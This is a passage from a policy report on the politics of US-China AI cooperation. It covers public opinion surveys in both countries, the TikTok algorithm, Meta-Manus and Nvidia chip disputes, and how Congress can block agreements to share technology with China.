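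More recent surveys also show both distrust and pragmatism. Chicago Council's *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 83 per cent of respondents did not consider the United States a friend of China. But a survey of 2,506 mainland adults between late October 2025 and early January 2026 found the public "ready to deal but not back down", according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026). Respondents particularly wanted the United States to treat China as an equal.

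China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* also reports that most respondents expected the trade conflict to end in a balanced agreement. The most common explanation, chosen by 45 per cent, was that both sides would find high tariffs too costly. Another 29 per cent thought inflation would make Washington back down. These answers are predictions rather than preferences, but a balanced deal should more easily satisfy a public that already expects one.

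Popular anger can cause damage that officials did not plan. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on international conflict and Chinese public opinion, found that nationalism during the 2012 island dispute reduced China's imports and investment from Japan. It also concluded that support for tough policies can shrink as people consider the drawbacks, which gives leaders a reason to back down.

Asking people to take a rival country's perspective may not help much. Quek and colleagues ran matching experiments in China and the United States on the security dilemma, in which each country's defensive steps look threatening to the other. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, people in both countries reasoned this way, and taking the rival's perspective could backfire when respondents felt their own identity or goals were threatened.

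### TikTok's algorithm

In the summer of 2020 Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold the American business. Many Chinese internet users called ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, a traitor for considering a sale. On 28 August the Chinese government added personalised recommendation technology to its list of controlled exports, so ByteDance now needed a licence to hand over the algorithm that chooses which videos each TikTok user sees.

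The rule followed the anger, but it also gave the government a veto over a forced sale and something to bargain with. The government's behaviour five years later suggests that bargaining mattered more. In September 2025, during trade talks with Washington, Chinese officials accepted a framework under which ByteDance would license the algorithm to a new American-controlled company. The deal closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent of the company, which would retrain the algorithm on data from American users.

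No visible protest followed. Censorship may have helped prevent it, but if so, the government was still able to make the concession. A license was also easier to defend than a sale, because ByteDance still owned the algorithm and officials could present the outcome as mutually beneficial.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that needs little supervision to carry out tasks such as booking a trip or sorting job applications. A company founded in Beijing launched it in March 2025, and Chinese commentators hailed it as the next DeepSeek. The company then moved to Singapore, cut most of its staff in China and stopped offering its services there. On 29 December Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it had bought Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion.

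On 8 January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said that it and other departments would examine Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the authorities barred two Manus founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reported. On 27 April the state planning commission ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, described the order as a one-line statement, and Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante* noted that the commission gave no other public explanation.

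By then the deal was largely complete. Manus staff had moved into Meta's offices, investors had received their money, and Meta had built much of the technology into its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*. In June early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reported that Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again and that its founders were still in charge. It is harder to know whether Meta has kept any of what it learned.

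Critics in China had complained about losing valuable technology and talent to an American company, and about the move to Singapore that made the sale easier. But there is little sign that they forced the government to act. If the government had been trying to calm the public, it probably would have explained its order and taken credit for it.

The order fits a wider policy much better. The Straits Times reported that regulators had also barred ByteDance, Moonshot and other technology companies from taking American investment without approval. The law firm O'Melveny (2026) considered the timing "hardly accidental", given the competition with the United States over AI. The official explanation, which Global Times repeated, was that officials had applied the law on foreign investment. Whatever the motive, an American partner in a joint AI project would have to plan for the possibility that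 Chinese officials would cancel an agreement even after people and technology had moved.

### The H20 and the "fourth best" chip

In a July 2025 television interview, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" and said the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips. The H20 was the fourth best. Senior Chinese officials reportedly found his remarks insulting.

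On 31 July the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a hidden way to track or disable it. Nvidia said the chip did not. Officials then privately urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20 and asked some to justify their orders.

Lutnick was trying to answer critics at home who thought Trump was giving too much away, but his answer made the H20 sales harder to accept in China. Putnam's idea that leaders negotiate at two tables, one international and one domestic, helps explain the problem, since each government can hear what the other tells its own public.

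Wounded pride probably affected the timing more than the policy. Avoiding the H20 suited the government's long-standing plan to replace American chips. Members of Congress had also proposed location tracking for exported chips, which gave the regulator a plausible reason for its questions. The anger that mattered seems to have been officials' rather than the public's, since officials gave companies much of their advice in private, where it could do little to satisfy the public.

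The H200 is a partial test of whether China only wanted a better chip, because Lutnick's insult would have been a much weaker reason to refuse a far better one. None of the approved H200s had shipped by May 2026. American testing requirements may explain some of the delay, but the lack of deliveries does not support the idea that a better chip was all China wanted.

### What Chinese officials said about AI in 2026

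In a July 2026 speech, Xi mentioned losing control of technology as a risk. In September, the week before his visit to Washington, China's state security chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official thought the article accurately reflected the government's private views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*.

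At about the same time, the Foreign Ministry responded to the American debate over AI safety by accusing Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and saying its approach would disrupt global AI governance. This was the kind of vague toughness that Weiss and Dafoe's respondents liked, and it did not commit the government to refusing anything. Trump and Xi had agreed in the spring to begin talks on AI safety, but officials had still not held the meeting they had planned before the September summit.

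The security chief's warning could make cooperation easier to defend inside the party, because a leader who cooperates to protect party rule is not obviously giving way to the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind its American competitors. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, disagreed, calling it "a huge leap" to assume that fear of uncontrollable AI would lead Beijing to want a negotiated solution, particularly if it believed it was behind.

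Remler's doubt is reasonable, since a government can respond to the same fear by tightening control over its own companies, as Beijing did with Manus. Americans in Mattes and Weeks's experiment were least willing to match a rival's gesture when doing so would leave their own country behind. If Chinese leaders and citizens feel the same way, preserving the American lead in AI would make an agreement more acceptable in Washington but less so in Beijing.

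## What Americans and Chinese say about cooperating on AI

Few Americans believe their country leads China in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, only 12 per cent thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI, while 36 per cent thought China was. Most of the rest thought the two were level or were not sure. A deal that preserved the American lead would therefore reassure few voters, and a president who signed one could still have to defend it to people who think China is ahead.

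Americans' answers also depend on what kind of cooperation they have in mind. Most want AI to develop more slowly under stricter rules, and most favour at least one kind of international limit, but most oppose selling China advanced technology.

### Slowing and regulating AI

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Seventy-three per cent said developing AI safely and responsibly mattered more for the United States than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 per cent said staying ahead mattered more. The poll ended on 20 September 2026, during a public argument over whether AI companies should slow down. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast,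 poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans.

Opinion is less clear when pollsters mention the risk of falling behind. In a Politico poll the same month, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). An April poll of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research found more support for accepting the risk of falling behind. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The results may differ because "falling behind" sounds like a defeat, while "stricter rules" sounds like ordinary consumer protection.

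CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a survey of 2,051 adults in which most wanted to slow AI without stopping it, but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. The United States could do both only if China developed AI even more slowly. That is an argument for an agreement between the two countries, though respondents may not have been thinking of one.

The way pollsters group answers can make the same opinion look quite different. Pew found that 43 per cent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reported that 79 per cent thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, based on a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological rivalry. Pew's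 43 per cent looks like a minority view because it leaves out the 34 per cent who answered "somewhat important". Including them brings the figure to 77 per cent, almost the same as Gallup's.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters on federal oversight of advanced AI, using eight wordings of the question. Support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. Because most respondents were in favour under every wording, the majority is probably real. But the poll is weak evidence of how voters would judge a deal with China, because a domestic safety law gives China nothing.

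### Common limits and safety information

A University of Maryland survey of 1,202 American adults from online panels, conducted in July and August 2025, found that 74 per cent favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. An international agency would enforce the ban. Respondents first read arguments on both sides, including the warning that a ban could give the upper hand to enemies who used such weapons (Program for Public Consultation, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

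Support had fallen from 81 per cent a year earlier, but it was still impressive given that respondents had heard the arguments against the proposal. The proposal was for a general treaty, however, and respondents did not have to consider relying on China's promises. In 2024 America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 74 per cent did not trust China to comply with limits on AI.

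The same group asked people twice whether they wanted the country to develop AI as quickly as possible. The share who did rose from 19 to 33 per cent after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, though half still preferred limits. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from asking again, but it suggests that opponents could attack an agreement by warning that China would take the lead.

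*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, which randomly varied several features of a policy to measure how much each one affected people's choices. People preferred international AI rules to national ones, but that does not mean they wanted rules agreed with a rival. When Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI, 42 per cent chose working with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent a few close allies, and 14 per cent working alone. None of the options Gallup reported included an adversary.

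An older experiment did name China. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They describe the experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short news article with one of three messages:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
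- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The race could increase that risk, and people should use AI for the good of all humanity.

All respondents then judged two statements. One supported more investment in military AI, even if it made the race worse. The other supported working hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so people's views on military investment barely predicted their views on cooperation.

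The messages had little effect. The plain warning about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but no message clearly increased support for cooperation. The statement on cooperation gave two very different examples, joint work between American and Chinese laboratories and common safety standards. Someone who supported common standards but opposed joint laboratory work could still have agreed with it, so the result is weak evidence of how people view pooling AI development.

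No large experiment since then seems to have varied the terms of an AI agreement with China. No major poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked Americans about exchanging safety information with China, such as accident reports or test results. Support would probably depend on whether people saw the exchange as a limit on both countries or as a technology transfer. Opponents would have some grounds for calling it a transfer, since a test that shows how someone could misuse a model also shows what the model can do.

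### Selling chips and models

For the American Compass AI and China Survey, YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters in early May 2026. American Compass is a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China. Respondents read a case for and a case against selling AI chips to China and chose a side. They then considered a compromise, selling only chips a year or two behind the best. In the end, 58 per cent wanted no sales at all, 33 per cent would sell only the less advanced chips and 9 per cent would sell the most advanced ones.

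Those figures also mean that 42 per cent would accept some sales and 91 per cent opposed selling the best chips. Selling older chips, roughly what Trump did with the H200, therefore has far more support than selling the newest, though still not a majority. The question may have understated opposition because respondents read that the United States was far ahead of China in chips. People in Mattes and Weeks's experiment were more willing to match a rival's gesture when their own country would end up ahead.

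Two Chicago Council surveys of about 1,000 adults each, in March and May 2026, also found broad opposition to technology sales. *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026) reports that 69 per cent supported prohibiting American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. The word "sensitive" probably encouraged people to agree. In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME, 63 per cent wanted to outlaw exports of powerful AI models to adversaries such as China.

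American Compass also asked opponents of chip sales for their reasons. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44 per cent chose the argument that AI would be especially dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian regime, while only 17 per cent chose the need for the biggest possible lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) similarly concludes that worry about China leading the world in AI came from broader views of China rather than from fear of AI itself. In its survey of 2,000 Americans, people who knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried about China's leadership. When Marco Rubio objected to ZTE in 2018, he likewise cared more about who benefited than about which rule the company had broken.

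Many Americans distrust China but still support some deals with it. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, 66 per cent of American Compass's respondents wanted him to seek more economic cooperation, and only 12 per cent wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies further. Even the most hawkish group preferred cooperation, by 55 to 24 per cent. In the Chicago Council's surveys, 72 per cent supported lowering tariffs in return for Chinese purchases of American farm goods. Many Americans evidently want to trade with China, but not in advanced technology.

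All these surveys came before the reports about Jensen and Alice Huang, which may have hardened opinion on chips.

### How to read Chinese answers

Few published surveys have asked Chinese people about an AI agreement with the United States, so most of the evidence concerns the wider relationship. In a 2025 survey by the Chicago Council and the Carter Center, 48 per cent of Chinese respondents wanted their country to share leadership in the world, and 41 per cent wanted it to be the dominant leader. Americans suspect China of greater ambition. In a 2026 Chicago Council survey, 78 per cent said China wanted to dominate.

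The distrust is mutual. In a survey described in China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity*, nearly three-quarters of Chinese respondents considered the United States a threat. People who hold this view could, without contradiction, support an agreement that limited what American companies build and oppose one that let American engineers into Chinese laboratories.

Chinese survey results need more careful reading than American ones. Respondents may hesitate to criticise the government, and they have seldom heard an open argument against its AI policy because censors remove much of the criticism. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the lack of debate to government control rather than public consent. Many academic surveys also use online panels, which tend to include too few older, poorer and rural people.

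Researchers can reduce the effect of respondents' caution with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "China should share AI research with the United States". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40 per cent of people agree with the added statement. This method protects respondents who have a private opinion, but it cannot show what they might have thought if debate had been freer.

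Chinese scholars can still argue for cooperation in public. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has warned in an essay that talk of an "AI race" shapes how people in both countries see the relationship and deepens mistrust. Her essay is stronger evidence that the authorities tolerate this view than that the public shares it. If Xi signed an agreement, most Chinese survey respondents would probably approve, and most might well also approve if he later cancelled it.

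### Why a majority may not protect a leader

American politicians have to consider which voters support an agreement as well as how many. The table compares how Republican and Democratic voters answered five questions.

| Position | Poll | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI safety rules even if development is slower | Vigers and Lall | 79% | 88% |
| Seek a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | University of Maryland | 75% | 77% |
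| It is extremely or very important for the US to lead in AI | Pew Research Center | 54% | 34% |
| Prohibit sensitive high-tech sales to China | Chicago Council on Global Affairs | 87% | 61% |
| Prohibit all AI chip sales to China | American Compass | 67% | 50% |

Republicans and Democrats are close on safety rules and the weapons treaty, and much further apart on rivalry with China. An agreement would therefore be politically safer if voters continued to see it as a safety measure, but its opponents would have a strong incentive to describe it as help for China.

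Supporters may also care less than opponents do. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of voters favour an agreement and 40 per cent oppose it. If 5 per cent of the supporters and 20 per cent of the opponents would change their vote because of it, the leader gains 3 voters in every 100 and loses 8, despite majority support for the agreement. The polls measured what people thought about AI and China, but not whether those views would change their vote.

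Opposition appears to be concentrated among older Americans, who are more likely to vote. Pew found that 56 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over thought leading in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. Among Republicans, 45 per cent of those under 50 saw China as a power to cooperate with, compared with 18 per cent of those over 65, according to Manhattan Institute figures cited by Responsible Statecraft, a website that favours a less confrontational foreign policy. A Republican president who signed an agreement would have most to fear from older voters, who turn out reliably in primaries.

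Opinion could also change once politicians take sides. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 22 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump. The parties agreed far less on other issues. Many voters apparently don't yet know their party's position on AI regulation. If one party's leaders attacked an agreement, some of their voters who had liked the idea in a survey would probably turn against it.

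Voters do not always follow their leaders, though. Months after Trump approved sales of the H200, 87 per cent of Republicans still wanted to prohibit sales of sensitive technology to China. Perhaps few had heard about his decision, or they disagreed with it but did not care enough to stop supporting him. Either way, he could have lost some Republican support if someone had made the issue matter to them.

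The blame can also come much later. Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, points out that both parties backed China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Republicans, especially Trump, later succeeded in blaming Democrats for much of the decline in American manufacturing, and voters came to see Democrats as weak on China.

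## How Congress can block an agreement to share technology

Members of Congress who oppose a deal with a rival can try to stop it instead of waiting for voters to punish the president. The table ranks their tools roughly by how well each works against a president determined to go ahead.

| Tool | Who can use it | How a president can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate consent to a treaty | 34 senators can defeat a treaty | Call the deal something other than a treaty |
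| Ban in law | Both houses, with the president's signature or two thirds of each house | Use any waiver in the law, or decline to enforce it |
| Ban on spending | The same, usually inside a spending bill the president needs | Use money or an agency that the ban does not cover |
| Required notice and a waiting period | The same | Give notice and wait |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | In practice, two thirds of both houses | Veto it |
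| Hold on a nomination | One senator | Offer assurances, or get the Senate to spend time on a vote |
| Investigation | A committee, or sometimes its chairman alone | Delay, or withhold documents |

The need for Senate consent is a limited obstacle, because presidents make most international agreements without it. They sign executive agreements on their own authority or under existing laws, as American officials did when they renewed the science agreement with China in December 2024. They can also make political commitments that have no legal force. The State Department must report executive agreements to Congress, and since 2023 it has also had to report the more important non-binding commitments.

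A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the president can commit the country to a militarily significant limit on its weapons. A president might therefore need a vote in Congress to limit military AI but not to build an AI model with China.

### Why disapproval needs two thirds

Before 1983, Congress often gave the president a power on condition that one or both houses could cancel his decisions by a majority vote he could not veto. In 1980, the House voted in this way to block Carter's shipment of uranium to India, which went ahead only because the Senate narrowly declined to join the House.

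The Supreme Court ended this arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the country. The House then passed a resolution reversing the decision for him and five other people. The court ruled that this vote changed a person's legal rights and was therefore legislation, which the Constitution requires both houses to pass and the president to have the chance to veto. Two weeks later, the court also rejected vetoes passed by both houses without going to the president.

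The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) notes that courts have generally struck down only the congressional veto and left the rest of each law in force. Presidents thus kept powers that Congress had granted on the condition that it could overrule their decisions.

Congress now often uses a joint resolution of disapproval to block an agreement. The president can veto the resolution and usually has a strong reason to, because it would overturn his own administration's decision. If every member votes, overriding the veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the president can save the deal with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

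Suppose 60 per cent of each house opposes an agreement. If it is a treaty, it fails, because only 40 senators support it. It also fails if the law requires both houses to approve it. But if the law lets the agreement take effect unless Congress disapproves, it goes ahead, because the president vetoes the resolution of disapproval and 60 per cent is too few to override the veto.

Congress could require its approval more often, but the Congressional Research Service warns that a crowded schedule could delay or kill proposals that most members support, and that Congress may be too slow when a decision is urgent.

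A resolution of disapproval can work when a new president inherits a decision he dislikes, or when a president thinks a veto would be too unpopular. But Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way, and the first version of the AI OVERWATCH Act was modeled on the process for arms sales. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

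### The Iran review law

In 2015 the Obama administration and five other governments were negotiating a deal under which Iran would limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was mainly about sanctions, but it also let American companies sell Iran passenger aircraft. Obama did not plan to submit it to the Senate as a treaty. In March, Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

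Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted Congress to have a formal review. Obama first threatened to veto Corker's bill, then accepted a softer version once many Democrats supported it. The Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 400 to 25. It set out these steps:

1. The president had to send Congress the full agreement, including any annexes.
2. He could not lift the sanctions in American law while Congress reviewed it. The review would last 30 days, or 60 if the agreement arrived during the summer, as it did.
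3. Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval, which would take away his power to lift those sanctions. It could also approve the deal or do nothing.
4. If he vetoed a disapproval, he had to wait a little longer while Congress tried to override him.

By early September, 34 senators had said they would support the deal, enough to sustain a veto. On 10 September, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution of disapproval, two fewer than the 60 required, so it never came to a final vote and Obama did not need to veto it. The next day the House rejected a resolution approving the deal by 269 votes to 162, but the agreement took effect despite majority opposition in both houses.

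Corker's law gave opponents the full text of the deal and two months to argue against it in public. Without the review, Obama could have begun waiving sanctions at once and shown Congress less, since earlier laws already let him waive most of them. A law requiring Congress to approve the deal would have let the House stop it alone, but Obama would probably have vetoed that law.

Cotton's warning proved correct. Trump left the agreement in May 2018 without a vote in Congress, and his administration cancelled the aircraft licences before Boeing had delivered any planes to Iran.

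### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011, Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that wrote NASA's budget, added a ban to a spending law. It barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies, unless a later law specifically allowed it. It also barred them from hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA sites. Congress has kept renewing the ban, most recently in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*.

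To veto the spending ban, a president would also have to reject the money for NASA and several other departments. Officials who ignore such a ban risk breaking a law against using public money without permission.

The Obama administration tested the ban almost immediately, when OSTP staff took part in talks with Chinese officials in Washington in May 2011. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use its control of spending to stop the president's representatives from conducting diplomacy. GAO disagreed and found that OSTP had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. Neither side took the dispute to court, so it remains unclear how far Congress can restrict scientific diplomacy in this way.

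The ban has exceptions. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* tells its researchers that projects are generally permitted if they include countries besides the United States and China. NASA can also go ahead with an activity after certifying to Congress that the activity carries no risk of giving China sensitive technology. It did this in 2023 to let American researchers apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back.

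Institutions have sometimes gone further than the law required. In 2013 NASA turned away Chinese scientists from a conference on planets outside the solar system, then relented after Wolf pointed out that the ban did not cover individuals. NASA also passes the restriction on to universities. Every grant applicant must declare that it is not China or a Chinese-owned company, according to Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026).

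The Wolf Amendment has prevented any major joint programme between NASA and China for 15 years, but it has not stopped China from building its own space station. The amendment is part of each year's spending law, so opponents could end it by leaving it out of the next one. A July 2025 House bill would make the amendment permanent but was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* (2025).

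### Missile-defence data and Russia

In 2011 the Obama administration hoped that cooperating with Russia on missile defence would reduce Russian objections to American missile defences in Europe. House Republicans feared that Russia would get secrets it could use against the system or pass to Iran.

Mo Brooks, an Alabama Republican, put limits on sharing technology with Russia in the House's version of the fiscal 2012 National Defense Authorization Act. According to Spring's *Seeking the Right Balance in U.S.–Russia Missile Defense Cooperation* (2011), the provision would have banned giving Russia sensitive technology such as "hit-to-kill", which destroys a warhead by crashing into it, but would have let the administration share less sensitive technology after making a certification to Congress.

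The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2011) strongly objected to this part of the bill, arguing that exchanging data with Russia might improve American and NATO defences. It threatened a veto over several other parts, but not this one.

Meanwhile Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, held up the Senate's vote on Michael McFaul, Obama's choice for ambassador to Moscow. Kirk wanted a written promise that Russia would not receive the data. The administration said it had no current plans to provide any, but that a promise as broad as Kirk wanted would prevent substantial cooperation, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Thwarts Pick for Russia Envoy* (2011).

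House and Senate negotiators replaced the House's ban with a notice rule, section 1244 (Congressional Record, 2011). The president had to notify four committees 60 days before giving Russia any classified missile-defence information, describe the information, explain what the United States would gain, and certify that adequate measures would protect it. Kirk dropped his hold on McFaul's nomination after receiving a letter of assurance from the White House, and he also cited the new rule. The Senate confirmed McFaul on 17 December.

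Obama signed the NDAA two weeks later. In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012*, he wrote that he would treat section 1244 as non-binding if it conflicted with his constitutional authority over foreign affairs (Obama, 2011). He also said he intended to keep Congress fully informed, but did not say what he would do if the two aims clashed.

Congress returned to a stricter rule after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In November 2015 it barred the Defense Department from spending money to give Russia hit-to-kill technology, related test data or other controlled missile-defence information. It extended the ban to China in December 2024. U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* shows that the ban applies in every fiscal year, so, unlike the Wolf Amendment, it does not need renewing. The ban makes an exception for early warning of missile launches, which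 could help either rival avoid mistaking an accident or a test for an attack.

The ban covers only the Defense Department's money, but that department holds most of the data, so a president has few ways around the ban. By 2015, however, little cooperation was left to prevent, so Obama gave up much less by accepting the ban than he would have in 2011.

### Bills against AI work with China

On 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's new model alarmed American investors, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have banned AI technology imports from China and exports to it, and stopped American companies from doing AI research with Chinese partners or investing in Chinese AI. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley,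 2025) quotes him as saying that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States".

The Hawley Act came closer than any other proposal to outlawing pooled AI development. It also applied to much ordinary work, since Americans and Chinese routinely use each other's published models and write papers together. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could damage American technical leadership instead of protecting it.

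The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and made no visible progress. In July 2026, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) still listed Hawley as the bill's only sponsor. It will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless Congress acts on it first.

Congress has had more success with narrower restrictions. In December 2025, it passed limits on American investment in Chinese AI as part of the NDAA. The three chip measures in the latest defence package would also restrict some of the equipment a joint project needs, though none bans joint research itself. Members evidently find it easier to agree on a list of products or investments than on a general ban.

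### An agreement to train a model together

Suppose an American president and Xi Jinping agree that one American and one Chinese AI company will jointly train a model to find and repair flaws in software. The companies will use Nvidia chips in a data centre in Singapore. Chinese engineers will visit the American company to learn its training methods, and each company will keep a copy of the finished model. The American government will contribute $500 million.

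| Step | What the president needs | Where Congress could stop it | What a later president could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the agreement | Nothing more, unless it is a treaty | Pass a law against it | Withdraw |
| Use chips in Singapore | An export licence, depending on the chips and users | Ban the use of those chips by Chinese companies | Revoke the licence |
| Teach the Chinese engineers | Visas, and licences for any controlled know-how | Ban joint AI research | Stop further visits |
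| Pay $500 million | Money Congress has approved for a suitable purpose | Refuse or forbid the spending | Cancel unpaid amounts |
| Hand over the model | A licence, if export rules cover it | Ban the transfer, or require notice and a delay | Nothing, once the Chinese company has a copy |

Officials who work for the president would decide most of the licences. Export law treats sharing controlled know-how with a Chinese citizen in the United States much like sending it to China, but the Commerce Department writes the detailed rules and can loosen them. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule requiring licences to export the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models.

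If the companies set up a jointly owned business, they would also have to deal with Treasury rules, which ban Americans from joint ventures with Chinese companies to develop models trained with more than about 10 trillion trillion calculations. The Treasury can grant exemptions in the national interest, so this obstacle too would depend mostly on whether the president was willing to defend the project in public.

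Refusing to fund the project would not necessarily let Congress block it, because the companies could pay for everything themselves. The Wolf Amendment would prevent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from planning the project with Chinese officials, but the State or Commerce Department could do so instead.

Timing would also favour the president. If he announced the project in March 2027, opponents could introduce a ban immediately, but he could veto it. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, so even if all of them voted to override the veto, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Opponents could avoid a separate veto fight by putting the ban in the NDAA, but that usually passes in December, and the companies might have finished the model by then. The NDAA's negotiators could also remove the ban,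 as they did with the ZTE amendment in 2018.

A law requiring 60 days' notice would be more useful for a technology handover than it was for the Iran nuclear deal, because the handover can't be reversed. Trump could restore sanctions on Iran in 2018, but no president could take back what a Chinese company had learned about training a model. The notice period would at least give opponents time to object before the handover.

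### Which tools bind a president

A ban already in force is the strongest barrier, but it depends on the president to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Trump then declined to enforce the law for a year while he arranged a deal. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores for almost a month in early 2025, until the attorney general assured them they would not face penalties.

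Companies may obey a ban even if the president does not. The government usually has five years to bring criminal charges, so an American company that joined a banned project could be prosecuted under the next president. Its lawyers would probably want more than a letter of assurance from the administration, particularly if the project was an advanced AI model with a Chinese partner.

Spending bans bind only the agencies they name, so they work best when no other organization can do the job. No other organization can replace NASA in a joint space mission or the Defense Department in sharing missile-defence data. But private companies own the leading American AI models, so a spending ban would leave much of a joint AI project unaffected.

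Notice rules, resolutions of disapproval, holds and investigations mostly make an agreement politically harder to pursue. That can be enough, as when Kirk used a single nomination to obtain a written promise. Holds have lost some of their force since 2025, when the Senate's Republican majority changed the rules so that it could confirm many nominees in one vote. But officials often give way to Congress even when the law does not require it. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of nearly 1,000 new legislative vetoes between the Chadha decision and the end of 2013. These are almost certainly unenforceable, but agencies may obey them anyway because they need the same committees' support for next year's budget.

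Opponents of pooling AI development would have the best chance of stopping it if they passed a ban before any president proposed a project. A president with no deal to protect has little reason to veto the ban, which would still bind a successor who wanted to cooperate.

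## Framing, sequencing and safeguards that made sharing survivable

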